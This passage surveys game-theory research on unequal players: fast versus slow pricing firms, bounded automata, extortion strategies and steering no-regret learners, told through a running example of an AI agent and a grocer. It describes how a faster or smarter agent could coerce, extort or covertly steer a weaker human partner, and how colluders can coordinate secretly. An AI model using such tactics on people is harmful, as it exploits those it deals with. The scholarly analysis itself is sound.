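The fast firm also needs a fairly large speed advantage. Even with full commitment, it earns less than the slow firm if it reacts late in the period. Their profits are equal when about 40% of the period remains after the reaction. When more than about half remains, the fast firm earns more than the 1.00 it would get from collusion.

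### A threat that works on an impatient player

Two equally fast firms in this example could try to share the collusive profit by charging 2 each, which would earn each firm 1 a period. Either could earn 1.33 for one period by undercutting the other, but would earn only 0.75 a period after cooperation collapsed. Grim trigger would sustain cooperation only if both firms had a discount factor of at least (1.33 − 1)/(1.33 − 0.75), or about 0.57.

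When one firm is fast, its slow rival can be much less patient and still cooperate. In *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals*, Brown and MacKay (2023) proved that a large enough speed advantage lowers the slow firm's required discount factor to zero, because the fast firm can punish a defection before the slow firm can move again. With the demand above, we calculate that this happens if the fast firm reacts within the first 43% of the period.

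The same is true of the grocer, whose gain from cheating lasts only a second. If she can change her behavior only on Fridays, cheating leads to a week of mutual defection, which deters her even if she cares about nothing beyond that week. Her impatience therefore no longer limits how unequal the arrangement can be. An agent that had committed to a rule could openly defect just under two-thirds of the time, earn almost 4.33 a year and leave her barely more than 1.

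How much the fast firm gets depends on the rule it chooses. Brown and MacKay also consider a harsher rule, under which the fast firm charges nothing if the slow firm disobeys. The slow firm could then earn at most 0.33 by disobeying so, as before, the fast firm could leave it 0.33 and raise its own profit to about 1.49, more than four times as much. If the fast firm instead promises to match the slow firm's price instantly, both charge 2 and earn 1 each.

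Customers lose far more than the two firms gain. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay. In this example it falls from 2.25 with neither advantage to about 0.97 with both, which is slightly worse for customers than collusion. The fast firm gains 0.46 and the slow firm 0.01, so an arrangement can be stable and leave neither player worse off while doing more harm than good overall.

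Brown and MacKay tested how much their result depends on its assumptions. If the fast firm faces ten slow rivals instead of one, it can still push prices 18% above the competitive level. If the slow firm cares about future profits, the coercive equilibrium still exists, but there may be others in which both firms respond to what happened in earlier periods. For instance, a patient slow firm might hold out for better terms if it expected the fast firm's managers to rewrite the rule.

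### A rival that sees only its own profits

So far the slow firm has understood the threat, but Brown and MacKay also studied a slow firm that knows nothing about its rival and learns by experiment. It tries two prices, sees which earned more, and keeps moving its price in the direction that raises its profit. If both firms learned this way and set their prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price of 1.

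The fast firm now uses a simpler rule. Once it sees the slow firm's price, it charges a fixed fraction of that price. The slow firm therefore wins fewer customers by cutting its price, and loses fewer by raising it, than it would if the fast firm didn't react. Its experiments lead it to raise its price to 1.33 if the fast firm reacts halfway through each period, and to 1.73 if the fast firm reacts instantly. In a simulation where the fast firm reacted after 30% of the period, prices settled within about 20 periods. Random changes in demand made prices more erratic along the way, but on average they reached the same level.

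When the fast firm reacts instantly, a slow firm that knows nothing about its rival earns about 0.87 by our calculation, and the fast firm earns about 1.07. A slow firm that understands the fast firm's threat perfectly earns less, 0.76. To steer a rival that is only experimenting, the fast firm has to reward each small step, so it gives up more profit than it would with a single all-or-nothing threat. More complicated rules might let the fast firm extract more.

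The weaker player's best defence against deception was to compare her results with what an honest partner would deliver. That comparison wouldn't help the slow firm here, because its profit rises at every step and ends above the competitive level. The firm therefore has no reason to suspect that anyone is steering it, though its customers would have reason to complain.

### Online shops

Real sellers differ in speed. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the prices of allergy medicines every hour for about a year and a half at five large American online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour. A third updated its prices once a day, and the other two updated theirs once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

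The fast retailers seemed to monitor the slow ones' prices. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed the price of a product, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual. They also charged less for identical products. The daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were about 30% higher.

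This fits the speed-only case in the table, where the slow firm charges more than the fast one. But the gap there is only 9%, and retailers differ in many other ways that could affect their prices, such as reputation and delivery. None of the five retailers changed speed during the study, so Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data to estimate what would happen if all of them set prices at the same moment. They estimated that unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%.

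Committing to an automatic rule can also go wrong. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

### A petrol retailer that became slow

In Melbourne, one company did change how fast it could respond to its rivals. Until 2016, the city's five major petrol retailers all subscribed to Informed Sources, a service that showed each of them the others' prices at every station, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Australia's competition regulator took them to court, arguing that the service helped them coordinate. Under a settlement, one of the five, Coles, left the service in April 2016. The regulator expected this to increase competition.

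Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) showed in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that it had the opposite effect. Informed Sources began sending people to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles stations each day, so the other four retailers could still follow Coles. But Coles could no longer follow them closely, and it began to change its prices less often than they did.

| | Coles | The other four |
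|---|---|---|
| Margin, Australian cents per litre | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Market share | −33% | +45% on average |
| Daily profit | +4% | +38% to +77% |

Margins rose by about half. Together the retailers earned an estimated A$33 million more each year.

To explain this, Byrne and colleagues use a model with a petrol station at each end of a street. Drivers choose a station by price and distance, and t is the cost of driving the whole length of the street. If the stations set prices at the same time, each charges t above its costs and earns t/2. If the slower station must set its price first and the faster one can respond, the slower station charges 1.5t above cost and the faster one 1.25t. Their profits rise to 9t/16 and 25t/32, a gain of 12.5% for the slower station and 56% for the faster one. The real retailers' gains were split in a similar way.

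The margins are the firmest part of this evidence because they come directly from retail and wholesale price data. The profit figures rely on a model of how drivers choose stations. The rise in margins lasted for years, and the researchers found no other large market change at the time that would explain it.

In the model, the slow station gains because its rival knows that it can't quickly cut its price. Byrne and colleagues suggest that, despite this gain, no retailer had left the service earlier because each would have preferred one of the others to leave, since the ones that stay gain so much more. They add that the gain from leaving would also have been small, because intense competition between stations makes t small. In a later study, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) argue that removing only one company from such a service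 may not stop the others from coordinating.

German petrol stations are a counterexample. Automatic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed suddenly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how quickly they responded to competitors. They report that adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. In markets with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted it than when none had.

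However, the full study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted the software, and didn't change when one station was fast and the other slow. This looks more like ordinary cooperation between two fast players who can see each other's moves. Consistent with that, stations that adopted the software became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. German stations must disclose their prices, so perhaps a station without the software wasn't slow enough to be at a real disadvantage.

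Unequal speed therefore doesn't always raise prices. Where it does, as in Melbourne, the faster side gets most of the gain. An online marketplace that limits how often sellers can change their prices also influences how they divide the profits.

### When being slow is an advantage

Coles gained a little from being slow, but its competitors gained much more, because the best reply to a high fixed price is to undercut it. In some other games, the best reply to a fixed choice is to go along with it, so slowness can help both players or give the slow one the larger share.

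Suppose the grocer and the agent need the same file format to exchange data. Each earns 2 per round if both use a new format, 1 if both use an old one, and nothing if their formats don't match. If they choose simultaneously each round, they could stay with the old format forever, because neither gains by switching alone. If they take turns, and each keeps its format until its next turn, one of them can switch and wait for the other to follow. The one that switches first gets 0 for one round and 2 in each round after that, which is at least as good as staying at 1 if δ is 1/2 or more.

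Yoon cites the general result that patient players with identical interests always reach the best outcome if they never move at the same time. To prove it, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, first showed that nobody leaves that outcome once they have reached it. A player would leave only to avoid a bigger loss later. But whoever imposed that loss would suffer it too, and would impose it only to avoid a still bigger one. The losses can't keep growing forever, because there is a limit to how much the players can lose. The result also holds if turns come at random and one player gets more of them than the other, so unequal speed does no harm here. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, because their interests are identical.

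The result depends on the players having identical interests. If their interests differ, one player might be able to punish the other while losing little itself, and many outcomes become possible again, as in the folk theorem.

Now suppose that each side prefers its own format. If both use the grocer's format, she gets 2 and the agent gets 1. If both use the agent's, she gets 1 and the agent gets 2. If their formats differ, neither gets anything. Until a deadline, each can see the other's current choice and gets chances to revise its own at random times, on average once a day for the grocer and ten times a day for the agent. Only the choices in place at the deadline count.

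The grocer gets the format she prefers. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, showed that when two players' payoffs mirror each other like this, the one with fewer chances to revise gets its preferred outcome, almost certainly if the deadline is far enough away. The reasoning works backwards from the deadline. If the formats still don't match shortly before it, either player would give in at the next chance, because a payoff of 1 is better than a high risk of 0. The outcome depends on how early each would start to give in. By Calcagno and colleagues' formula, the agent would start with 5.4 hours left and the grocer with only 1.6 hours left.

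She may not get another chance to revise before the deadline, so the agent can't expect her to change her mind in time. She can hold out for longer because she can be fairly sure that the agent will get another chance. Since both know this, the agent accepts her format well before the deadline.

In this game, a player who loses little from a mismatch can also hold out for longer. But to overcome a tenfold difference in speed, the slower agent would need a payoff of more than 0.9 from a mismatch, compared with 1 from giving in.

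If both players prefer the same outcome, they reach it no matter how often each can revise their choice, even if their payoffs aren't identical. The deadline makes this possible by ruling out an endless series of punishments. Three or more players may not reach the outcome they all prefer if their interests differ too much.

The slow player's advantage depends on the fast player knowing that the slow player can't easily revise its choice. The agent can easily see that the grocer is slow, so it has reason to believe she will stick to her choice. The agent could try to get the same advantage by binding itself never to give in, much as the fast firm in Brown and MacKay's model binds itself to a pricing rule. But it would have to convince her that it couldn't change its mind, even though it can act every second. If it succeeded, it would gain the advantage of commitment and keep its speed.

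## How much more computing power does it take to exploit a weaker player?

Suppose the grocer and the agent move at the same pace, see every move and are equally patient, and differ only in that the agent can carry out far more complicated strategies. Game theorists often measure a strategy's complexity by the size of the finite automaton that can play it. A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. Its instructions specify its starting state, its move in each state, and its next state, which can depend on the other player's move. Its size is its number of states.

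Grim trigger needs only two:

| State | Move | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

Tit for tat also needs two states, but it returns to state 1 when the other player cooperates. Most strategies are far too complicated for any real computer. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than all the world's books have letters.

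A bigger machine still can't push the grocer below 1 a round in the running example, because the grocer can always defect, even with a one-state machine. Prediction is more useful in the earlier heads-or-tails game, known as matching pennies, which the agent wins if the two choices match. The winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so both average 0 if they choose at random.

### Finding the pattern

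Suppose the grocer's machine has n states and doesn't make random choices during the game. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) describes a much larger machine that eventually beats it in every round. Its instructions cover every possible machine of size n, and it starts by playing the moves that would beat the first of these. When the grocer makes a move that doesn't fit, it switches to a candidate that fits every move so far and plays to beat that candidate's next move. There are only finitely many candidates, so the larger machine eventually stops making mistakes.

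However, the list of candidates is very long. In matching pennies, there are 2^n × n^(2n) ways to write the instructions for a machine with n states, which is 64 for two states and about 10^23 for ten. Ben-Porath's large machine may need n times that many states.

Neyman describes a smaller machine that guesses the grocer's moves instead. It picks a random sequence of n moves that she might make next and plays the winning replies. If all n guesses are right, her machine must have returned to an earlier state, because it has only n states. Neyman's machine then guesses where the repetition began and replays its own moves from that point. If this guess is also right, the two machines repeat a loop in which the grocer always loses. If any guess is wrong, Neyman's machine tries again with a new sequence.

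A random sequence of n guesses is right with probability 1/2^n, so the number of attempts needed, and therefore the size of the machine, grows roughly as 2^n. This is about a thousand for n = 10 and about 10^30 for n = 100. In general, Neyman proves that the weaker player's payoff falls to its pure-strategy security level as n grows if the larger machine has at least e^(Kn) states, where K is any number greater than the logarithm of the number of moves open to the weaker player. This level is the most the weaker player can guarantee against an opponent who knows each of its moves in advance. In matching pennies it is −1, which means losing every round.

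### Choosing a cycle at random

The grocer can defend herself by choosing her machine at random before the game starts. Suppose her machine has 1,000 states, and she flips a coin 1,000 times and programs the machine to repeat the results in a cycle. The agent may know that she did this, but it doesn't know the results.

The state of the agent's machine at the start of one of her cycles determines how it will guess during that cycle, given the moves it sees. From any one starting state, the chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 flips correctly is about one in 7 billion. If the machine has a million states, the chance that any of them does this well is at most about one in 7,000. A machine a thousand times larger than hers will therefore almost certainly win fewer than 60% of rounds.

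Ben-Porath's theorem generalizes this argument. Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the larger one has Q(n). If ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, then the larger machine's advantage also tends to zero in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This condition holds when Q(n) is n² or even n^10, so a machine of that size has no advantage in the limit.

Counting states exaggerates how well the weaker player is protected. A memory of 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, can be in 2^100 different states. If the grocer repeats a cycle of 100 moves, a short program can record her moves, notice the repetition and win every round from then on. This program has vastly more states than her machine, but any phone could run it.

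In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang show that a similar approach works in matching pennies against every finite automaton that doesn't randomise during play. Their program repeats a test sequence of moves and uses the replies to infer which state the opponent is in. It then builds up a winning run from that state, one move at a time. If a run that used to win now loses, the program must have treated two different states as the same, so it lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. A machine with n states has only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, so the computing time and number of rounds the program needs are polynomial in n, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

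### Fresh randomness

The grocer is much safer if she keeps flipping coins during the game. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if she has fewer than 900 flips for a game of 1,000 rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can average at least 0.1 a round, which means winning about 55% of the time. The opponent considers every way the coins could have fallen, predicts the move that most of these possibilities imply, and then discards the possibilities that her actual move rules out.

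With 900 coins there are 2^900 possibilities, too many for a real computer to examine. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players can do only a polynomial amount of computing, a small number of random bits is enough, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The grocer could use one to stretch a short secret random number into a long series of moves that the agent can't distinguish from coin flips.

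She shouldn't rely on her own sense of what looks random, though. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, note that people are bad at producing random sequences. They also extend the main results on matching pennies to all two-player zero-sum games. In some other games, players need only a fixed number of random bits, however many rounds they play, for example when each player has some equilibrium of the stage game that gives it more than its minmax payoff. Each player can then keep the other to a predictable pattern by threatening to take away that extra payoff.

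### Stronger threats and worse bargains

Prediction affects cooperation by changing the minmax payoffs, and therefore the punishments each player can use. Suppose the running example has two ways to defect, heads and tails. If both players defect, the agent gets 2 and the grocer 0 when their choices match, and the reverse when they don't. The other payoffs stay the same, so each player still gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone still gets 5.

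If neither can predict the other, each has a minmax payoff of 1, as before. If the agent can predict every move the grocer makes, it can hold her payoff to 0, and she can't hold its payoff below 2.

| | Agent can't predict | Agent can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer's minmax payoff | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's minmax payoff | 1 | 2 |
| Most the grocer can get | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Most the agent can get | 4.33 | 5 |

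The last two rows give the limits of what patient players can sustain under the folk theorem. The agent's best bargain improves and the grocer's gets worse. An even split also becomes harder to sustain, because the agent now loses only 1 a round if cooperation ends. The discount factor the agent needs rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did when the agent had an outside option worth 2. The grocer's falls to 2/5, because she would lose more.

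Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, describe the same pattern for players with unequal memories. A large enough advantage raises the stronger player's minmax payoff and lowers the weaker one's. With a smaller advantage, the folk theorem holds almost unchanged. Ben-Porath proved that when the larger machine's size is less than exponential in the smaller one's, the set of equilibrium payoffs in a long two-player game approaches the set for players with no limit on machine size.

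A limited player can also make cooperation possible when both players know which round is the last. Standard theory predicts that players will defect in every round of such a game. Neyman shows that players can cooperate in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, with average payoffs close to 3 for both, if the smaller machine's size grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. The larger machine can be any size.

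Even if the smaller machine has more than enough states to count the rounds, the players can agree on a pattern of cooperation so complicated that following it leaves too few states for counting. If both machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds, they can follow the pattern and still count, and cooperation breaks down again.

### The tyranny of the weak

More computing power can also be a disadvantage. Gilboa and Samet (1989) show in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* that an unlimited player facing a finite automaton has a dominant strategy, one that does best whichever automaton it faces, as long as every state of the automaton can be reached from every other. The unlimited player can learn how the automaton works and then play the best reply. In some games, the weaker player can exploit this strategy through what Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

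For example, the grocer could play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a machine of 17 states. It repeats a cycle of five rounds, defecting in the first three and cooperating in the last two. If the agent ever defects, the machine defects for the next 12 rounds and then restarts the cycle. A patient agent that works this out will cooperate in every round, because it then averages 1.2 and would average less with any alternative. The grocer averages 4.2. This is the same unequal division as in the earlier lottery, but now the weaker player gets the larger share.

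The grocer's advantage is a form of commitment. Her machine can't change its strategy, so the agent adjusts its own. But the grocer can rewrite the machine's instructions, and if the agent expects her to do so after a few bad months, it may wait instead of going along with the scheme. Blackmail also doesn't work in a zero-sum game, since the weaker player has nothing to offer. Gilboa and Samet show that in such a game the unlimited player drives the automaton down to its security level.

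Fortnow and Whang object to the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because it excludes what they call vengeful strategies, which may punish a player forever for one early move. Grim trigger is vengeful because it never leaves its second state. An agent that defects once to see what happens would lose the grocer's cooperation for good. Always opening with cooperation doesn't solve the problem, because another machine might punish that forever.

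They therefore allow the learner a grace period. A strategy counts as eventually dominant if, after some number of early rounds, it does as well as any other strategy that made the same early moves. By this standard, a player with unlimited computing power can learn to do its best against any finite automaton, though its early moves may already have ruined its chance of cooperation.

Learning can also take a very long time in the prisoner's dilemma. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player has made a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. With a code of 20 moves, the machine needs only 21 states, but whatever strategy the other player uses, some code will take more than a million rounds to find. A million rounds take 12 days at one round a second, or about 20,000 years if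 the grocer's machine responds once a week.

Greater intelligence doesn't help here, because a wrong sequence gives no clue to the right one. Learning is much faster in matching pennies, because every loss reveals something and the opponent can't reward or punish earlier moves.

If the weaker player can use any program that runs in polynomial time, the stronger player may never learn to respond well. Fortnow and Whang construct such a program for a prisoner's dilemma in which the highest payoff is 4. Some strategy averages 4 against this program, but any strategy that a computer can carry out averages at most 2.5.

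*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for learning algorithms. Liu and colleagues measure regret, which is how much better a player could have done with the best strategy in hindsight, given how its opponents would have responded. If opponents can react in any way to the whole history of play, the average regret per round never shrinks to zero in the worst case. They get positive results by limiting how strongly play can depend on the past.

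The more common measure of regret treats the opponents' moves as fixed. Two players who minimise that kind of regret in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, because each ignores how its moves affect the other's. A powerful learner with the wrong objective can therefore do worse than tit for tat.

### Unequal memory and secret codes

Another way to limit a player is to let it remember only the most recent rounds. Neyman reports that Lehrer proved a result much like Ben-Porath's in 1988: if one player remembers n rounds and the other m(n), the longer memory gives no advantage in the limit when ln m(n)/n tends to zero. The player with the shorter memory again uses a random cycle, and can make it much longer than its own memory by using its last few moves to keep its place. A player that remembers 20 rounds can in principle follow a cycle of about a million moves. An opponent whose memory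 is too short to see the cycle repeat can learn little from the moves it remembers. Peretz (2012), in *The strategic value of recall*, later gave an explicit formula for the value of such games.

Memory of recent rounds is a different resource from automaton size. Ben-Porath gives the example of a player who punishes a first-round defection forever but forgives later defections once the partner returns to cooperation. This strategy needs only three states, but remembering a fixed number of recent rounds is not enough to play it, because the player must never forget the first round.

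All these defences assume that the opponent can see the player's moves. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) studies two players who can't see each other's moves and must each repeat a fixed cycle. A player whose cycles can be twice as long as its opponent's can secure almost the same payoff as random play without randomising. It chooses a cycle whose length is a prime number greater than the opponent's maximum, so the opponent's cycle can't stay in step with it.

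Secrecy becomes more powerful with three players, because two of them can coordinate against the third. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails while the grocer names a side, and she loses 1 if both agents chose the side she named. If the agents flip separate coins, she loses an average of 0.25 a round. If they both follow one coin flip that she can't see, they always choose the same side, and her average loss rises to 0.5.

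Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, shows that players can coordinate secretly even if all their communication is public. He assumes that players are limited to polynomial-time computing and can use trapdoor functions, which are hard to reverse without a secret key. The folk theorem still holds, but each player's minmax payoff is now the lowest payoff the others can hold it to by coordinating secretly, which can be lower than the usual minmax payoff.

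In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) explain how the players can do without separate messages. After a player cheats, the others use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number, then generate matching punishments from it. The cheater can't predict the next move, despite seeing all the earlier ones. To make the threat credible, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment and have the players change their keys often, so that nobody gains much by breaking one.

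A player with enough extra computing power could break the code and escape the heavier punishment. A much longer memory also protects a player. Bavly and Peretz prove that if two players remember k rounds and the third remembers m, the first two can coordinate against the third only in proportion to k/m. Several people with short memories would therefore find it hard to coordinate secretly against an agent with a very long memory, unless they had another way to share secrets.

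### Moves that are not in the table

Most of these theorems describe what happens as machines become very large and games very long, and they usually assume that players care only about their long-run average payoff. An agent that discounts the future might not think it worth spending a million rounds learning to exploit the grocer. The theorems also limit only the complexity of the strategies a player can carry out. Ben-Porath distinguishes this from the difficulty of choosing a strategy, and assumes that even the weaker player can consider every machine of its size. A real grocer might not think of a good defence even if his computer could run it.

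The models also fix the list of possible moves in advance, so extra computing power only helps the agent choose among them. A more intelligent agent might find moves outside the list, such as a new use for her sales records that raises its payoff from cheating, or a way to win over her customers without her. She can guarantee herself 1 a round by always defecting only because the table lists everything the agent can do to her. A single move she hadn't thought of could remove that guarantee, even though exponentially more states may not be enough to beat a random cycle.

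## Does the player that adapts faster get the larger share?

If a player switches strategy whenever another one offers a higher payoff, a partner that can predict those switches can exploit the player by influencing which strategies offer higher payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a simple fixed rule can take most of the surplus this way, even from a partner with a longer memory that changes its strategy far more often.

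### A rule that takes three-quarters of the surplus

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described rules that fix the ratio between the two players' gains. If X uses such a rule against Y, their average payoffs satisfy

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

whatever Y does. Press and Dyson call these extortion strategies, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. If the agent chooses χ = 3, its gain over mutual defection is always three times the grocer's.

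The agent needs to remember only the previous round. One version of the rule for χ = 3 is:

| Previous round | Chance that the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the grocer cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*, give a short proof that rules like this work. Count the agent's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and compare that with its chance of cooperating next. With the numbers in the table, the change is always 1/26 of

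(agent's payoff − 1) − 3 × (grocer's payoff − 1).

After mutual cooperation, this expression is 2 − 6 = −4, so the chance falls from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. If only the grocer cooperated, it is 4 + 3 = 7, so the chance rises from 0 to 7/26. A probability can't keep rising or falling, so the changes average out to zero over a long game. The expression must also average zero, so the agent gains three times as much as the grocer.

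The proof assumes nothing about how the grocer plays. Press and Dyson also showed that she can't escape the ratio by remembering more rounds or by switching strategies rapidly. All she can affect is how much there is to divide. If she cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds, we can work out the averages:

| How often the grocer cooperates | Grocer's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
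| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Suppose she tries small changes to her strategy and keeps the ones that raise her payoff. Each step towards cooperation helps her, so she ends up cooperating every time while the agent defects in four rounds out of eleven. Press and Dyson simulated a player who learns like this against an extortioner with χ = 5. In ten runs, which differed in how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy, the payoffs always ended at 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. They had no proof that learning always ends there, but found no exceptions in many more runs.

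A higher χ gives the agent a higher payoff as long as the grocer keeps cooperating. The earlier lottery, which paid the agent 4.2 and the grocer 1.2, is equivalent to a χ of 16. As χ increases further, the agent's payoff approaches 4.33 and the grocer's approaches 1, which leaves her almost no reason to cooperate.

Another of Press and Dyson's rules lets the agent set the grocer's average payoff at any level between 1 and 3, whatever she does. By raising and lowering that level, it could reward her for almost any pattern of behaviour and so train her to adopt it. It would have to change the level slowly, because it can judge her behaviour only by averaging over many rounds.

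### Refusing to cooperate

The learner in these simulations treats the agent's rule as fixed. A grocer who realises that the agent could change its rule can instead defect until it offers better terms. Defecting lowers her payoff by 0.91 a round and the agent's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare her position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

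Refusing makes sense only if the agent might give in. Suppose she knows that it will eventually settle for an even split, the payoffs are yearly rates, and she discounts at 5% a year. Then holding out is worthwhile if the agent gives in within about 16 years. If the agent has fixed its rule and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers her payoff.

People do refuse extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were those of the running example, in units of ten euro cents.

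Two of the programs were extortioners, with χ at 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and they took the larger share of any loss when payoffs fell below 3. All four programs made full cooperation the most profitable choice for the student.

| Program | Program's average payoff | Student's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 1.92 | 1.28 |
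| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 2.80 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate, compared with one out of 30 facing a generous program. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 0.11 less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 0.29.

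Hilbe and colleagues think that a concern for fairness explains much of this, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But reciprocity alone could produce a similar result. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The extortion programs defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who copied the program's last move would never have started cooperating, even without recognising the extortion.

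Extortion did better in a later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016). When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, and people eventually cooperated about equally with both. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since people had time to learn which choices earned them more and no reason to hope that holding out would change the program's strategy. An AI agent that can show its partner that its rule is fixed may therefore be able to extort more than a person open to persuasion could.

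People also extort one another when conditions favour it. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), people with more power than their partners soon began to exploit them and gained a good deal. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), a bonus for whichever player finished ahead kept extortion going.

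### Steering a learning algorithm

Not every learner can be extorted. A no-regret learner, which drives the usual kind of average regret towards zero, ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so it and an extortioner each get only 1 a round. It avoids extortion by giving up cooperation. Press and Dyson's victim was vulnerable because it judged whole strategies by what they earned, taking into account how the extortioner responded to each.

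In other games, a player who plans ahead can do well against a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, the planner can average almost its Stackelberg value against any such learner. This value is the most the planner could get in a single game by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond.

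Against some learners, the planner can get more. In this example, adapted from theirs, the planner chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The planner's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If the planner commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

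Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, while Middle's total falls to −500. The planner then switches to Bottom. After a few rounds Left's total drops below zero and the learner moves to Right, where the planner earns 2 a round. The learner would now earn 1 a round from Middle, but Middle's total doesn't climb back to zero until the game is over. The planner averages almost 1 a round and the learner about 0.

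The learner has almost no regret by the usual measure, because no single column would have earned it more than about 0 over the whole game. A stricter measure, swap regret, also counts what the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. Playing Middle in place of Right would have earned it nearly 500 more. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner that keeps its swap regret low. The same limit applies if the learner has only two moves, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

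The learner in this example loses because it adapts too slowly. A learner that judged each column by only the last ten rounds would have moved to Middle soon after the planner switched to Bottom, and the planner would then have lost 2 a round. But the planner profits because it can predict the learner, and a fast learner can be as predictable as a slow one.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can be extremely hard, even for a planner that knows exactly how it learns. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied mean-based learners, a large class that rarely play a move whose total payoff has fallen far behind that of another move. They proved that no polynomial-time planner can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible result unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy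 to check is also easy to solve).

The proof turns a hard network problem, finding a large set of points with no links between them, into a game. The planner must spend rounds activating a point before earning any reward from it, and activating two linked points leads the learner to moves that limit the planner's reward. A planner that could always find a nearly optimal sequence of moves could therefore solve the network problem.

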